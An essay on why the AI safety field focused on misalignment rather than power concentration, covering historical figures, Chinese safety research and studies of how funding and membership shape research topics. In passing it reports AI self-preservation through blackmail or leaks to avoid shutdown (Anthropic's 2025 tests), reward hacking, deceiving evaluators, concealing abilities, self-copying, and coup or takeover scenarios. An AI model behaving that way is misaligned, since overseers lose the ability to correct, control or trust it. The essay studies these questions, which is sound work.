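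Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart had seen more clearly than almost anyone where computers were going, but he still lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, which no small team can supply.

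He then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap grows if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks if rivals can copy one another, share standards or own parts of each other's firms. He thought that farmers and industrialists had won less lopsided victories than the earliest forms of life because information leaked more easily by their time, and he expected it to keep leaking. Someone who fears a single dominant winner should therefore encourage whatever narrows the gap.

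This is close to a research programme on power concentration. In his reply, Yudkowsky objected to calling an innovation "unfriendly" just because one competitor comes to dominate. He wrote that a mind more powerful than any other "can be quite Friendly" if it doesn't kill people or tell them what to do. He agreed with Hanson's list and added to it, but said he focused mostly on how a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. He named antitrust policy and binding agreements to share the proceeds as subjects that *others* often focused on. So in 2008 he knew of a line of work on limiting power and left it to other people, because he thought a dominant agent's values mattered more than its dominance.

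Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, a vocabulary and a theory of rational choice, but after three years of argument and an in-person debate in 2011, they still worried about different things.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, also disagreed with the founders. He joined Bostrom's institute and in 2019 published *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which he argued that AI would develop as a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task such as translating, designing a circuit or testing another program. People could then use superhuman abilities without building a single agent with far-reaching goals. He also argued that a system of such services is not equivalent to a utility maximiser. Like Hanson, he understood the founders' argument but did not think it described the machines people would build.

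### Fear of machines without the theory

Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he published "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, 81 years before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. He had read Darwin, and he reasoned that people bred machines as nature bred animals, giving them more and more power to regulate themselves. In the end, he wrote, "we shall find ourselves the inferior race", and he recommended destroying every machine. In his account, machines become stronger and people become dependent on them, but the machines don't pursue a wrong goal.

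Novelists came closer to the later argument. In a 1947 story, Jack Williamson imagined robots built "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", which interfere with everything people do and lobotomise those who resist. Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is about a program that spreads through computer networks, tries to survive and gather resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Omohundro listed the same drives thirty years later. Muehlhauser describes these plots in terms that Bostrom invented later, which makes them sound more like arguments than they were, but the events he describes are in the stories. Of the 12 writers whose work he quotes or describes, only von Neumann and I. J. Good are known for contributions to decision theory.

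Norbert Wiener knew game theory and distrusted it. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he called von Neumann's perfectly intelligent, perfectly ruthless player a perversion of the facts about people. He came to the problem of misalignment through fables and engineering rather than axioms. In his 1960 essay he argued that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want, and he compared such machines to magic that grants wishes literally.

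Wiener had raised the risk of power concentration earlier. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he discussed a French friar's idea of a machine for governing. He feared that a person or group would use such a machine to increase their control over everyone else, though he thought the machine was too crude to seize control for itself. He had already thought about who would own his inventions, having publicly refused in 1947 to supply his work to the military. His position therefore helps explain what he noticed, but he was also an "affluent white man with technical training", which shows how little that description predicts.

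Two older writers inside the circle influenced the Extropians without using the theory. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who spoke at their first conference in 1994, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines "threaten our existence". He thought we should build them anyway, because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would destroy a culture that had not grown fast enough to cope. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced many Extropians to nanotechnology, Drexler wrote that states have always needed their people as workers and soldiers, but a state with intelligent robots could discard anyone and still prosper. The book, which members of the circle knew well, described the danger of the ruler with the drones 14 years before Yudkowsky founded his institute.

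### Good's route to the worry

Irving John Good's case seems at first to support the internalists. Good, a British mathematician, argued in the early 1950s that rational people maximise expected utility, and he worried about powerful machines long before the Extropians existed. In 1959 he predicted that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". He thought this might bring utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why switching off the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not fear for their jobs and having them well paid, and then replace them with robots.

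None of this needs expected utility. Good used that theory in his reasons for taking up the subject. He wrote that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about it. This multiplies a small probability by a large stake, with the researcher as the decision-maker rather than the machine. Effective altruists later chose their causes in much the same way. The theory may thus have influenced which problems AI safety researchers chose, even where it contributed nothing to the picture of the machine.

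Good also thought that if unconscious machines replaced us, the result would be pointless and have zero utility. He ranked this above many human societies, in which most people lived in misery and a few in luxury, because he thought those societies had negative utility. He also said that we should watch the motivation of machines "just as we should with politicians". Later writers used the same arithmetic to rank misaligned AI first among their concerns, but Good found in it a reason to fear domination by other people more than one kind of machine takeover.

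Good's friends also complicate the comparison. During the war he broke German naval codes at Bletchley Park under Alan Turing, and the two talked about thinking machines. In a 1951 lecture Turing said that machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control. Either Good's theory or his friends could have led him to the same view, as with Yudkowsky half a century later, so we cannot tell from his case alone which of them mattered.

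### Whether the idea was ripe

Butler, Wiener, Good and Yudkowsky all arrived at some version of the worry. Robert Merton argued in a 1961 paper that such repetition is how science normally works. Sociologists had listed about 150 discoveries that two or more people made independently, and *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an academic blog, quotes his conclusion that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery made only once needs a special explanation. Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished, and others later found them without his help. If Darwin had died young, we would credit Wallace with the theory of natural selection. The historian Brooke recalls another of Merton's arguments, that scientists race to publish because they expect somebody else to make the same discovery.

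An internalist can argue that if several people with different lives had the same idea, the idea must have been ready to be discovered, and the details of any one life don't matter much. On this view, someone else would have founded the field if Yudkowsky had chosen another career.

Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough investigators have turned to a problem, whether because of "emerging social needs", developments within the science, or both. Scientists far apart make the same discovery because much the same social and intellectual forces act on them. Multiple discovery is therefore evidence against explaining a science by the peculiarities of one person, but it doesn't show that developments within the science alone led to the idea, since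 a war or a new industry could turn many people to the same question at once.

The number of people looking also matters. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, finds that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people know will be big and less common for other ideas. Few people in 1959 or 2000 thought that the motives of future machines would be a big subject, so we should expect fewer independent discoveries of it and ask whether the known ones were really independent.

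Several of these people did not arrive at their worries independently. Turing ended his 1951 prediction by citing *Erewhon*, the novel that grew out of Butler's newspaper article. Good worked with Turing. Vinge quoted Good at length in his 1993 essay on the singularity, and Yudkowsky took the idea of the singularity from Vinge. Muehlhauser describes the ideas growing gradually "as they passed from mind to mind". Even people who work separately can share a source. Darwin and Wallace, for example, worked separately on natural selection, but both credited Malthus's essay on population.

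Shared reading does not refute the internalists, since people may pass on an argument because it is good. But it means that the older writers are not independent evidence, and that science fiction could have led the founders to the conclusions internalists credit to the axioms. Wiener comes closest to being independent of the others, and he feared rulers as well as machines.

### Researchers in China

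Chinese researchers should be a good test of whether background shapes what people worry about, because they work in another language, under another government and for other employers. Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, describes her employer, Concordia AI, as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. In its Spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems over the previous six months, and identified 11 groups that wrote a substantial portion of them. Some tested language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness".

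These themes persisted in Chinese research and policy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter on the first months of 2025, covers papers on superalignment, OpenAI's term for controlling systems much more capable than people. A later issue mentions a paper on how readily AI agents copy themselves. China's latest official safety framework lists models that acquire resources without permission, deceive their evaluators and conceal their abilities, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* in The Indian Express. Taken at face value, this favours the formal lineage, because people far from Oxford and Berkeley are studying the problem the founders posed.

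The vocabulary, though, suggests that these researchers took the problem from the English-language field. "Power-seeking" and "superalignment" are that field's terms, and researchers who had discovered the problem for themselves would probably have named it themselves. There were also many contacts with the field. Ng gave her talk at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation in California, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists her with contributors from Oxford, Berkeley and the safety company Apollo Research. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the experts who lead China's counterpart to the British and American institutes had strong international connections beforehand, and that its main job so far is to represent China abroad, which gives it good reason to adopt its partners'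 agenda.

Chinese engineers do have their own source of concern in the systems they build. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, quotes a June paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team calls reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing the task, "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". The founders made the same argument, and the Qwen team had watched it happen. The team may have learned the phrase from abroad, but it did not need a foreign donor to show it the behaviour. Donors can't explain much of this work in any case. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent AI safety groups in China have almost no money, partly because the law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party.

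Position seems to matter more when officials decide how much weight to give a danger. AI Safety in China reports that one state-affiliated think tank accepted that very capable AI could escape control, but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in 2026 for companies to slow down, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed this as a "self-serving bid for profit", explaining his call by his position as a founder. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* adds that Beijing presents American attempts to stop Chinese firms from training on American models' output as a bid for technological hegemony, a complaint about concentrated power from the side that fears being subject to it.

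It is much harder to learn what Chinese researchers think about political power in their own country. Someone in Beijing who worried that the government would use AI to make its rule permanent would be unwise to say so in print, so the lack of such papers is almost no evidence about what researchers believe. Chinese safety research is good evidence of how the misalignment agenda spread and whether engineers find it useful once they have it, but we can't learn from it whether people with no contact with the agenda's founders would have started with misalignment.

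### The four groups together

| | In or close to the founders' circle | Outside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Used rational-agent theory | Yudkowsky and Bostrom: a machine with the wrong goals. Hanson: how far one competitor gets ahead. Drexler in 2019: building a single agent when services would do | Parkes and Wellman: rules for economies of machines. Von Neumann: no stated worry about machines' goals. Good: the aims we give machines |
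| Did not use it | Moravec: machines will replace us, and we should build them anyway. Drexler in 1986: states that no longer need their people | Butler: machines becoming the dominant species. Wiener: machines given the wrong purpose, and rulers who use machines |

The table rules out the strict form of both explanations. Wiener feared machines with the wrong purpose without relying on the theory, so the theory wasn't necessary. Von Neumann and Hanson had the theory but worried about other things, so it wasn't sufficient. The circle wasn't necessary either, because Good and Wiener worried before it existed, and it wasn't sufficient, because Hanson, Moravec and Drexler all disagreed with Yudkowsky from within it or close to it. Each influence could still have made the worry more likely, but we can't tell how much from eleven famous people, because we would need to know what proportion of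 each group worried.

These people are also a biased sample. We read Butler on machines because he feared them, and nobody has collected the opinions of Victorians from similar backgrounds who didn't. One reader of Muehlhauser's timeline complained that it was a "cherry picked set" without sceptics. Muehlhauser asked for examples of sceptics from before 1993, but people rarely write rebuttals of a fear that hardly anyone has expressed.

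The people who used the theory divide more clearly by what they expected of machines than by who their friends were. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected a machine to get so far ahead that nobody could correct it, and their main concern was its goals. Parkes, Wellman, Hanson and Drexler (by 2019) expected many systems that would trade with, copy or check one another, and they were more interested in the arrangements between them. The expectation of a runaway leader is an idea, which fits an internalist explanation, but the theory's axioms don't imply it. It also wasn't enough to make someone worry, since Moravec expected machines to outgrow us and welcomed them.

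The lower row is most relevant to the neglect of power concentration. Wiener and Drexler had both written about people using intelligent machines to dominate others, and Drexler's book was popular among the people who later worried about misalignment. So the founders had read about the danger but focused on misalignment instead, and Yudkowsky, at least, explained why in writing.

### How far Hanson's case moves the odds

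It is tempting to treat Hanson as decisive, since he had so much in common with Yudkowsky. A calculation with invented numbers shows why he isn't. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the theory or the founders' position did most to produce the agenda. If the theory did, a man who knew it well and heard Yudkowsky's argument at length would probably have come round, and we might give a 30 per cent chance to his ending up where Hanson did. If position did, we have to remember that Hanson shared Yudkowsky's friends but not his occupation. He was a professor of economics, whose colleagues study competition for a living, so we might make the chance 40 per cent. We multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the two:

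1 × (0.3 / 0.4) = 0.75

At odds of 0.75 to 1, the probability that the theory had the most influence is about 43 per cent, down from 50. Someone who thinks Hanson's job made no difference would use 30 per cent both times, so the probability would stay at 50.

It would take eight independent cases of the same strength to bring the probability down to about 10 per cent (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). The eleven people in the table provide far fewer than that. Some of them are evidence for the opposite conclusion, and Hanson and Drexler both held positions at Bostrom's institute, so counting them as two cases would partly count the same conversations twice.

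## Whether research topics shift when money and membership change

Hanson, Drexler and the nine others in that comparison are too few to show how much the theory or the founders' position mattered. Studies of whole fields have more data. If money or membership largely decides what researchers study, their topics should change soon after the funders or members change, even when the theory stays the same. Economists have tested this in medicine and in American universities.

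### The price of a change of direction

The economist Kyle Myers studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside $2–3 million for work on a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. Winners might have been moving towards the topic anyway, so Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic, but both differences faded after four to five years.

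Myers also estimated how much money it takes to make a scientist change direction, based on which competitions scientists entered and how far those were from their earlier work. By his estimate, a scientist would have to expect about $4 million before changing direction by 30 per cent, far more than any common NIH grant pays.

The cost of changing a scientist's direction depends on how the change is measured. Myers put the cost of a different, "qualitatively small" change at an extra $1 million a year in an early draft's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The abstract of the published paper, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), gives no figure and concludes only that a small change takes a substantial amount of money. The ranking of the two influences is clearer. The American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, *Nudging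 science in new directions* (2020), reports that similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the size of the fund. Being in the top 1 per cent of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

These results make it unlikely that donors could have set AI safety's agenda by offering established computer scientists grants of ordinary size. Donors might influence a field more cheaply by funding students, who have not yet specialised and so have little earlier work to leave behind, but Myers did not measure this.

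### When a leading scientist dies

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this idea in the life sciences. From a list of 12,935 eminent scientists, they identified 452 who died while still active between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61. They used keywords and the wording of titles and abstracts to find the subfields each had worked in, then compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived.

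After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Outsiders, who had never worked with the star, published 8.6 per cent more, and within five years their extra papers had fully offset the decline. The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent.

The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's central questions, but they brought ideas from elsewhere. All the growth came from papers that cited nothing from within the subfield. In this case, new members changed how the field approached its problems more than which problems it worked on. If the same happened in AI safety, we would expect recruits from machine learning to bring new methods to misalignment without necessarily asking whether it was the right problem.

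Azoulay and his colleagues found little sign that the stars had used grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge them. But fewer entered where the star's collaborators formed a tight network, or held posts that let them limit access to money and publication. AI safety has had a tight network and few donors, so outsiders may have had trouble there too. However, Azoulay and his colleagues warn against applying their findings to other fields, which organise collaboration differently, and much of AI safety grew up outside the journals and grant panels they studied.

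### When the students change

The founders'-position explanation often rests on who the researchers were. Truffa and Wong (2024), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, asked instead whether the people around researchers affect their topics. Between 1960 and 1990, 76 all-male American universities that did research in suitable fields began to admit women. They did so mainly for financial reasons, because applications were falling, and not because their professors wanted to study women. Because the universities switched in different years, Truffa and Wong could compare those that had just switched with those that had not. This comparison accounts for the influence of the women's movement on all of them.

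One study of universities that began admitting women used a database of more than 200 million papers, about a million from those universities, and identified gender-related work by keywords. Three to six years after a university admitted women, its researchers were producing 44 per cent more gender-related papers. On average, 79 additional women led to one additional paper a year.

Only 6 per cent of the increase came from the change in the researchers' gender mix. Researchers who were there before the switch, most of them men, increased their gender-related papers by 57 per cent. Truffa and Wong point to new courses, joint papers with female colleagues, and psychology professors' frequent use of undergraduates as experimental subjects. Because of this last factor, the result may slightly overstate how much researchers' interests changed. A psychologist who began reporting sex differences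 because both sexes were now available as subjects would count as having changed topic, even if his interests were the same.

This study still suggests that Crawford and other critics may have looked at the wrong variable. The number of men among AI safety's founders explains less than whom the founders met every week. Yudkowsky and Bostrom met many people who expected machines to surpass humans, and they did not teach large classes of students with other concerns.

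### A table of 323 events

In July 2026 one author posted online a table of 323 dated events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, including new organisations, papers, grants and public statements, with a source for each. The share of events in the category "foundations and strategy", which covers philosophical work on the long-term future, the theory of ideal agents, value learning and forecasting, fell from 67 per cent in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026. The share for technical work on AI systems rose to about 60 per cent. Grants for governance, meaning research on laws, institutions and policy, rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $3.6 million in 2021 and $18.4 million in 2023.

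Work on foundations fell from 67 per cent of the table's events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent of its non-grant events in 2024–2026. The number of recorded events on foundations was almost the same in both periods, at six of nine in the first and about five of 82 in the second. The share fell because the compiler recorded many more events on other topics. Some of that growth comes from more detailed searching, since the compiler acknowledges having searched recent years in far more detail than early ones.

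The table starts in 2005, too late to cover the field's origin, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both already published their worries about misaligned machines. It can show how the field changed afterward, but not why it began with misalignment.

Its categories also don't sort work by the danger it addresses. Governance includes work on preventing accidents and on limiting the power of companies and governments. A theorem about ideal agents and an experiment on a language model fall into different categories, though both may be about misalignment. The fall from 67 to 6 per cent is therefore evidence of a change in methods, and could have happened without any change in the dangers people feared.

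The table is more useful for the order in which money and research arrived:

| Direction | Research | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) | About 34 papers in 2020, 657 in 2025 | About $1 million in all |
| Training models on human ratings | 25 papers in 2021, 1,777 in 2025 | None in the table |
| Evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities) | Specialist organisations from 2022 | About $97 million, nearly all in 2024 and 2025 |
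| Governance | Fewer papers than the grants would lead one to expect | $0.4 million in 2018, $18.4 million in 2023 |

Donors cannot have caused the growth of interpretability research by paying for it, since they paid for so little of it. The first groups specializing in evaluations formed before most of the money arrived, and much of that money came from governments. Grants seem to have come before the research in governance, the theory of ideal agents and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves).

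The paper counts come from keyword searches, so they include some irrelevant work. The grant figures leave out the salaries that companies paid. Anthropic and other companies employed many of the people who wrote about interpretability and human ratings, so companies may have spent heavily on research that cost donors little.

### Three changes at the same time

AI safety's funding and membership both changed between 2015 and 2023. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, of which $30 million was a grant to OpenAI, and reached $81.7 million in 2021. From about 2020, large language models became the most plausible route to very capable AI. Researchers who could train and test these models joined the field, often by taking jobs at the companies that built them. From 2023, several governments set up their own safety institutes.

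Research on the theory of ideal agents declined during the same years, and the table lists few events in agent theory after 2021. MIRI, which had turned to formal mathematics in 2013, moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Bostrom's institute at Oxford closed in April 2024.

An internalist would attribute this decline to language models. The theory described an agent with an explicit utility function, and nobody wrote one for a language model. Researchers could now experiment on the models, so it made sense to set the axioms aside. An externalist would point out that donors found the theory harder to justify once other projects could show results, and that the new recruits had trained as engineers. Both explanations predict the same decline in the same years. If donors changed their minds because of what language models could do, the change in funding was also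 partly an effect of the models.

Fear of misalignment persisted after rational-agent theory lost its place, which suggests that it did not depend on the theory. Researchers reproduced the old predictions with new methods. Anthropic stress-tested 16 models in 2025 and reported that they resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid a shutdown, roughly as Omohundro expected of his chess robot. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, observe that people in research and policy still use many of the concepts that MIRI and Bostrom's institute emphasised, including "agents", "corrigibility" and "alignment".

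The worry may have persisted because new evidence replaced the theory as a reason for it, in which case the field behaved as a science should. Or newcomers may have learned from existing members which behaviour to look for, designed tests for it, and found some. The second possibility need not make the findings false, but it does help explain why so many tests concern machines that resist their owners and so few concern machines that help their owners do something terrible. It would be just as easy to test whether a model would help a company head get round her board.

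### Work on power concentration

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*. Davidson already worked in the field. Filan (2025), who interviewed him in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, introduced him as a researcher at the Forethought institute who had worked on how fast AI might improve and, more recently, on the threat of people using it to stage a coup. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about how fast AI might improve.

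The new argument is close to the old one. In the simplest story of an AI takeover, people build a superhuman AI that is misaligned and seeks power, and it seizes power for itself. Davidson and his colleagues change the middle step so that a small group controls the AI, which seizes power for the group. They consider this danger comparable in importance to an AI takeover and much more neglected. The change amounts to replacing the paperclip agent with a company head. It required no new mathematics, and a reader of Omohundro could have made it in 2008.

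Another 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann, David Duvenaud and others, describes a slower process that recalls Drexler's 1986 warning about states that no longer need their people. If AI takes over the roles in which states and companies need people, people could lose their influence without anyone staging a coup. This danger differs somewhat from power concentration, because even those at the top might end up with little control. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described a mixture of the two, in which growing inequality and a declining ability to understand events leave a small elite in charge.

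According to *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours' guide for people choosing a career, a few dozen people at a handful of organisations work on the danger, and fewer do so full time. Most of the people who helped shape this area had been in the field for some time. The acknowledgements in *New 80k problem profile*, which announced the guide, include Davidson and Duvenaud, as well as Holden Karnofsky, who had once needed years of persuasion to support work on AI risk, and Adam Bales, the philosopher who criticised the argument from the axioms.

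The existing members' change of topic is more like what happened in the coeducation study, where professors who were already there took up the new subject, than what happened in the study of dead scientists. But we do not know that Davidson and the others changed because they had new colleagues. They might instead have read something, noticed what companies were doing, or finished what they had to say about takeoff speeds.

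#### How members explain the earlier neglect

The post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human*, written by someone trying to understand why priorities had since shifted towards power concentration, offers one reason for the earlier focus on misalignment. A misaligned AI may have goals so alien to ours that it has no use for people, whereas human rulers usually want other people around, if only to rule over them. Someone whose main aim is to prevent extinction would therefore work on misalignment first.

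This is a good internal reason for the original ranking, but it can't explain why the ranking changed, because it was as sound in 2025 as in 2004. It also applies only to people who consider extinction far worse than a permanent tyranny.

A second explanation is that nobody can use AI to rule unless someone can make it obey, so the question of who controls AI comes after the question of how to make it obey. Yudkowsky had put the question of who controls AI second for this reason. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* assumes that people have more or less solved the problem of making an AI do what its operators want, which it calls "a tall ask". This ordering could explain the timing, because by 2025 companies were selling systems that usually did what people asked, which made obedient machines easier to take seriously.

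Effective altruists' test of neglectedness once made power concentration look like a crowded subject, but now it favours work on the problem. 80,000 Hours grants that many people work on power concentration in general, but it counts only those who study how AI could make it worse, and so finds the problem neglected. The result depends on how the problem is defined, and anyone could have used the narrower definition ten years earlier, so the test doesn't explain the change by itself.

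Some members have doubted that the obvious remedies for power concentration would help. Spreading AI widely makes it harder for one group to monopolise it, but also gives dangerous tools to more people. A researcher who expected every remedy to backfire might have thought the problem serious and still worked on something else.

A less flattering possibility is that members had trusted the companies and lost some of that trust. By 2025, AI companies had become much richer and closer to governments, and people who had once expected to influence the companies had reason to reconsider. This explanation also fits the timing, but because obedient systems and powerful companies arrived together, we can't tell from the date of the change which mattered more. We would need each writer's drafts and correspondence from the months before the change of topic.

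### Incentives inside the companies

Richard Ngo, whose earlier essay described the community's tendency to gather power, worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that researchers who called their work "alignment" played a major part in making AI more capable, until the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. He blames this partly on how they justified their projects.

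A researcher who chooses projects by their likely effect on the distant future can nearly always imagine a future in which her preferred project helps. If she wants to train larger models, she can argue that safety research needs them, or that steady progress now will prevent a sudden jump later. Prestige, money and closeness to power can then determine which project she prefers, and she can justify it by its effect on the future. In Ngo's opinion, other members seldom corrected such reasoning because they were afraid to criticise powerful people in public.

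One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model search the internet. As Ngo remembers it, the project's leader, John Schulman, presented it as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about safety joined. The project became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment in AI.

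At DeepMind, some people argued that language models were a safer route to general AI than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers there then built a language model and trained it with reinforcement learning from human ratings, as others did at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ngo thinks people who truly feared reinforcement learning would have hesitated, so he takes this as evidence that they were rationalising. His inference is weaker than he suggests, because these people might have feared agents that learn by competing in simulated worlds but thought human ratings were a much milder use of the method. Ngo also acknowledges that the arguments may have been reasonable at the time.

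Ngo's best evidence is about himself. While writing, he reread an old post by Adam Shimi about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI. He also says that closeness to money, prestige and power was a large part of why he joined the company. The historians' dispute over Forman showed how rarely anyone finds a document that connects a scientist's opinion with outside pressure. Ngo's vote was recorded at the time, but his explanation of it is a later recollection, and one vote is limited evidence.

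This account adds a more specific mechanism to the one in Ngo's earlier essay: people who depend on AI companies for jobs will be slow to ask whether those companies have too much power. But it can only explain why the neglect lasted, because Yudkowsky had already put the question of control second in 2004, before OpenAI existed.

Ngo's history also includes internal causes. He credits Paul Christiano with two predictions that turned out well: that AI would improve gradually, and that researchers could reach very capable AI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Both were good reasons to study neural networks instead of ideal agents. So the incentives need not have caused the move away from agent theory, though they may have determined what researchers did afterward.

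By the rule of reflexivity, we should ask the same questions about Ngo. He has left OpenAI, wants the field to halt and start again, and hopes to revive agent theory as a way to understand neural networks. Those commitments would make a story of corruption attractive to him. Explaining choices by hidden motives is also risky because one can claim such a motive for any choice, saying that a researcher who joins a company wants prestige and that one who refuses wants to look principled. To be testable, the account needs to make a prediction, such as that researchers will criticise a company less after it hires them and more after they leave, even if their knowledge of the technology has changed very little.

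### Using the collapse of FTX

To separate the effect of money from the effect of ideas, a historian needs a change in funding that had nothing to do with the research. The best candidate is the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. Its charity, the FTX Future Fund, announced plans to give about $160 million when it launched that year. Between February and August it gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety, including $6.6 million to Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. After the collapse the funding stopped, and some recipients had to return money they had already received.

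The failure of a cryptocurrency exchange has no bearing on whether misalignment is a good topic. In that respect it resembles the sudden deaths that Azoulay and his colleagues studied. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, so any recipients who changed topic in 2023 may have been short of money or reacting to ChatGPT.

A comparison group can deal with this. Suppose a historian finds researchers who lost FTX grants and similar researchers whose money came from other donors. Everyone saw ChatGPT, but only the first group lost its funding. With invented figures for the share of each group's papers that concerned misalignment, the result might look like this:

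| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost FTX money | 60% | 35% | −25 points |
| Had other donors | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

The second group's fall of 10 points estimates the effect of everything that happened to both groups. The remaining 15 points are the estimated effect of losing the money:

−25 − (−10) = −15

Comparing two groups shows the effect of a change in money or membership only if the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A historian could check whether they had followed similar trends in earlier years, as Azoulay and his colleagues did with their subfields.

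This comparison would still be hard to interpret. Other donors may have taken over funding for the recipients they thought most promising, which would hide part of the effect. The FTX fund may also have favoured unusual people who would have changed topic anyway. And the $18.7 million supported fairly few researchers, so a moderate effect might be indistinguishable from chance. Totals for the whole field can't replace this comparison. Governance grants, for instance, rose from $10.3 million in 2022 to $18.4 million in 2023 despite the collapse.

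Which topics people moved to would be as interesting as whether they moved. If researchers who lost their grants took up whatever the remaining donors preferred, that would favour a funding explanation. If they kept studying misalignment for less pay, they probably had some other reason to.

### Assigning fellows to mentors

Membership is harder to change by accident, but fellowship programmes, which place newcomers with an experienced researcher for a few months, could change it deliberately. Mentors normally choose fellows who already share their interests, so we learn little about the placement's effect when a fellow ends up working on the mentor's subject.

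A fellowship programme could ask applicants and mentors to rank each other. When an applicant ranks two mentors equally and both would accept her, a lottery could assign her to one of them. One mentor might work on misalignment and the other on power concentration. Two years later, someone who does not know the lottery results would record each fellow's research topic.

Suppose 100 fellows take part, 50 with each kind of mentor, and that 35 of the first group and 20 of the second are working on misalignment two years later. That is 70 per cent against 40, a difference of 30 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance, is

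√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 points. The true effect would then probably lie between about 11 and 49 points, so we could be fairly confident that mentors matter but not how much. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of only 10 points, around the middle of the scale, a programme would need nearly 400 fellows in each group. Several programmes would have to pool their results over some years.

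Before the lottery, the fellows could also answer questions on expected utility and on the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom, to measure how well they know the theory. If those who knew it well mostly chose misalignment whichever mentor they had, that would support the formal-lineage explanation. If they followed their mentors as readily as the other fellows did, that would support an explanation based on networks.

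People who apply to such a programme have already decided that AI is dangerous, so the results would apply to how the agenda spreads, not how it began. A few months with a mentor is also a weaker influence than years on a mailing list, so a whole community might have a larger effect than any lottery could measure.
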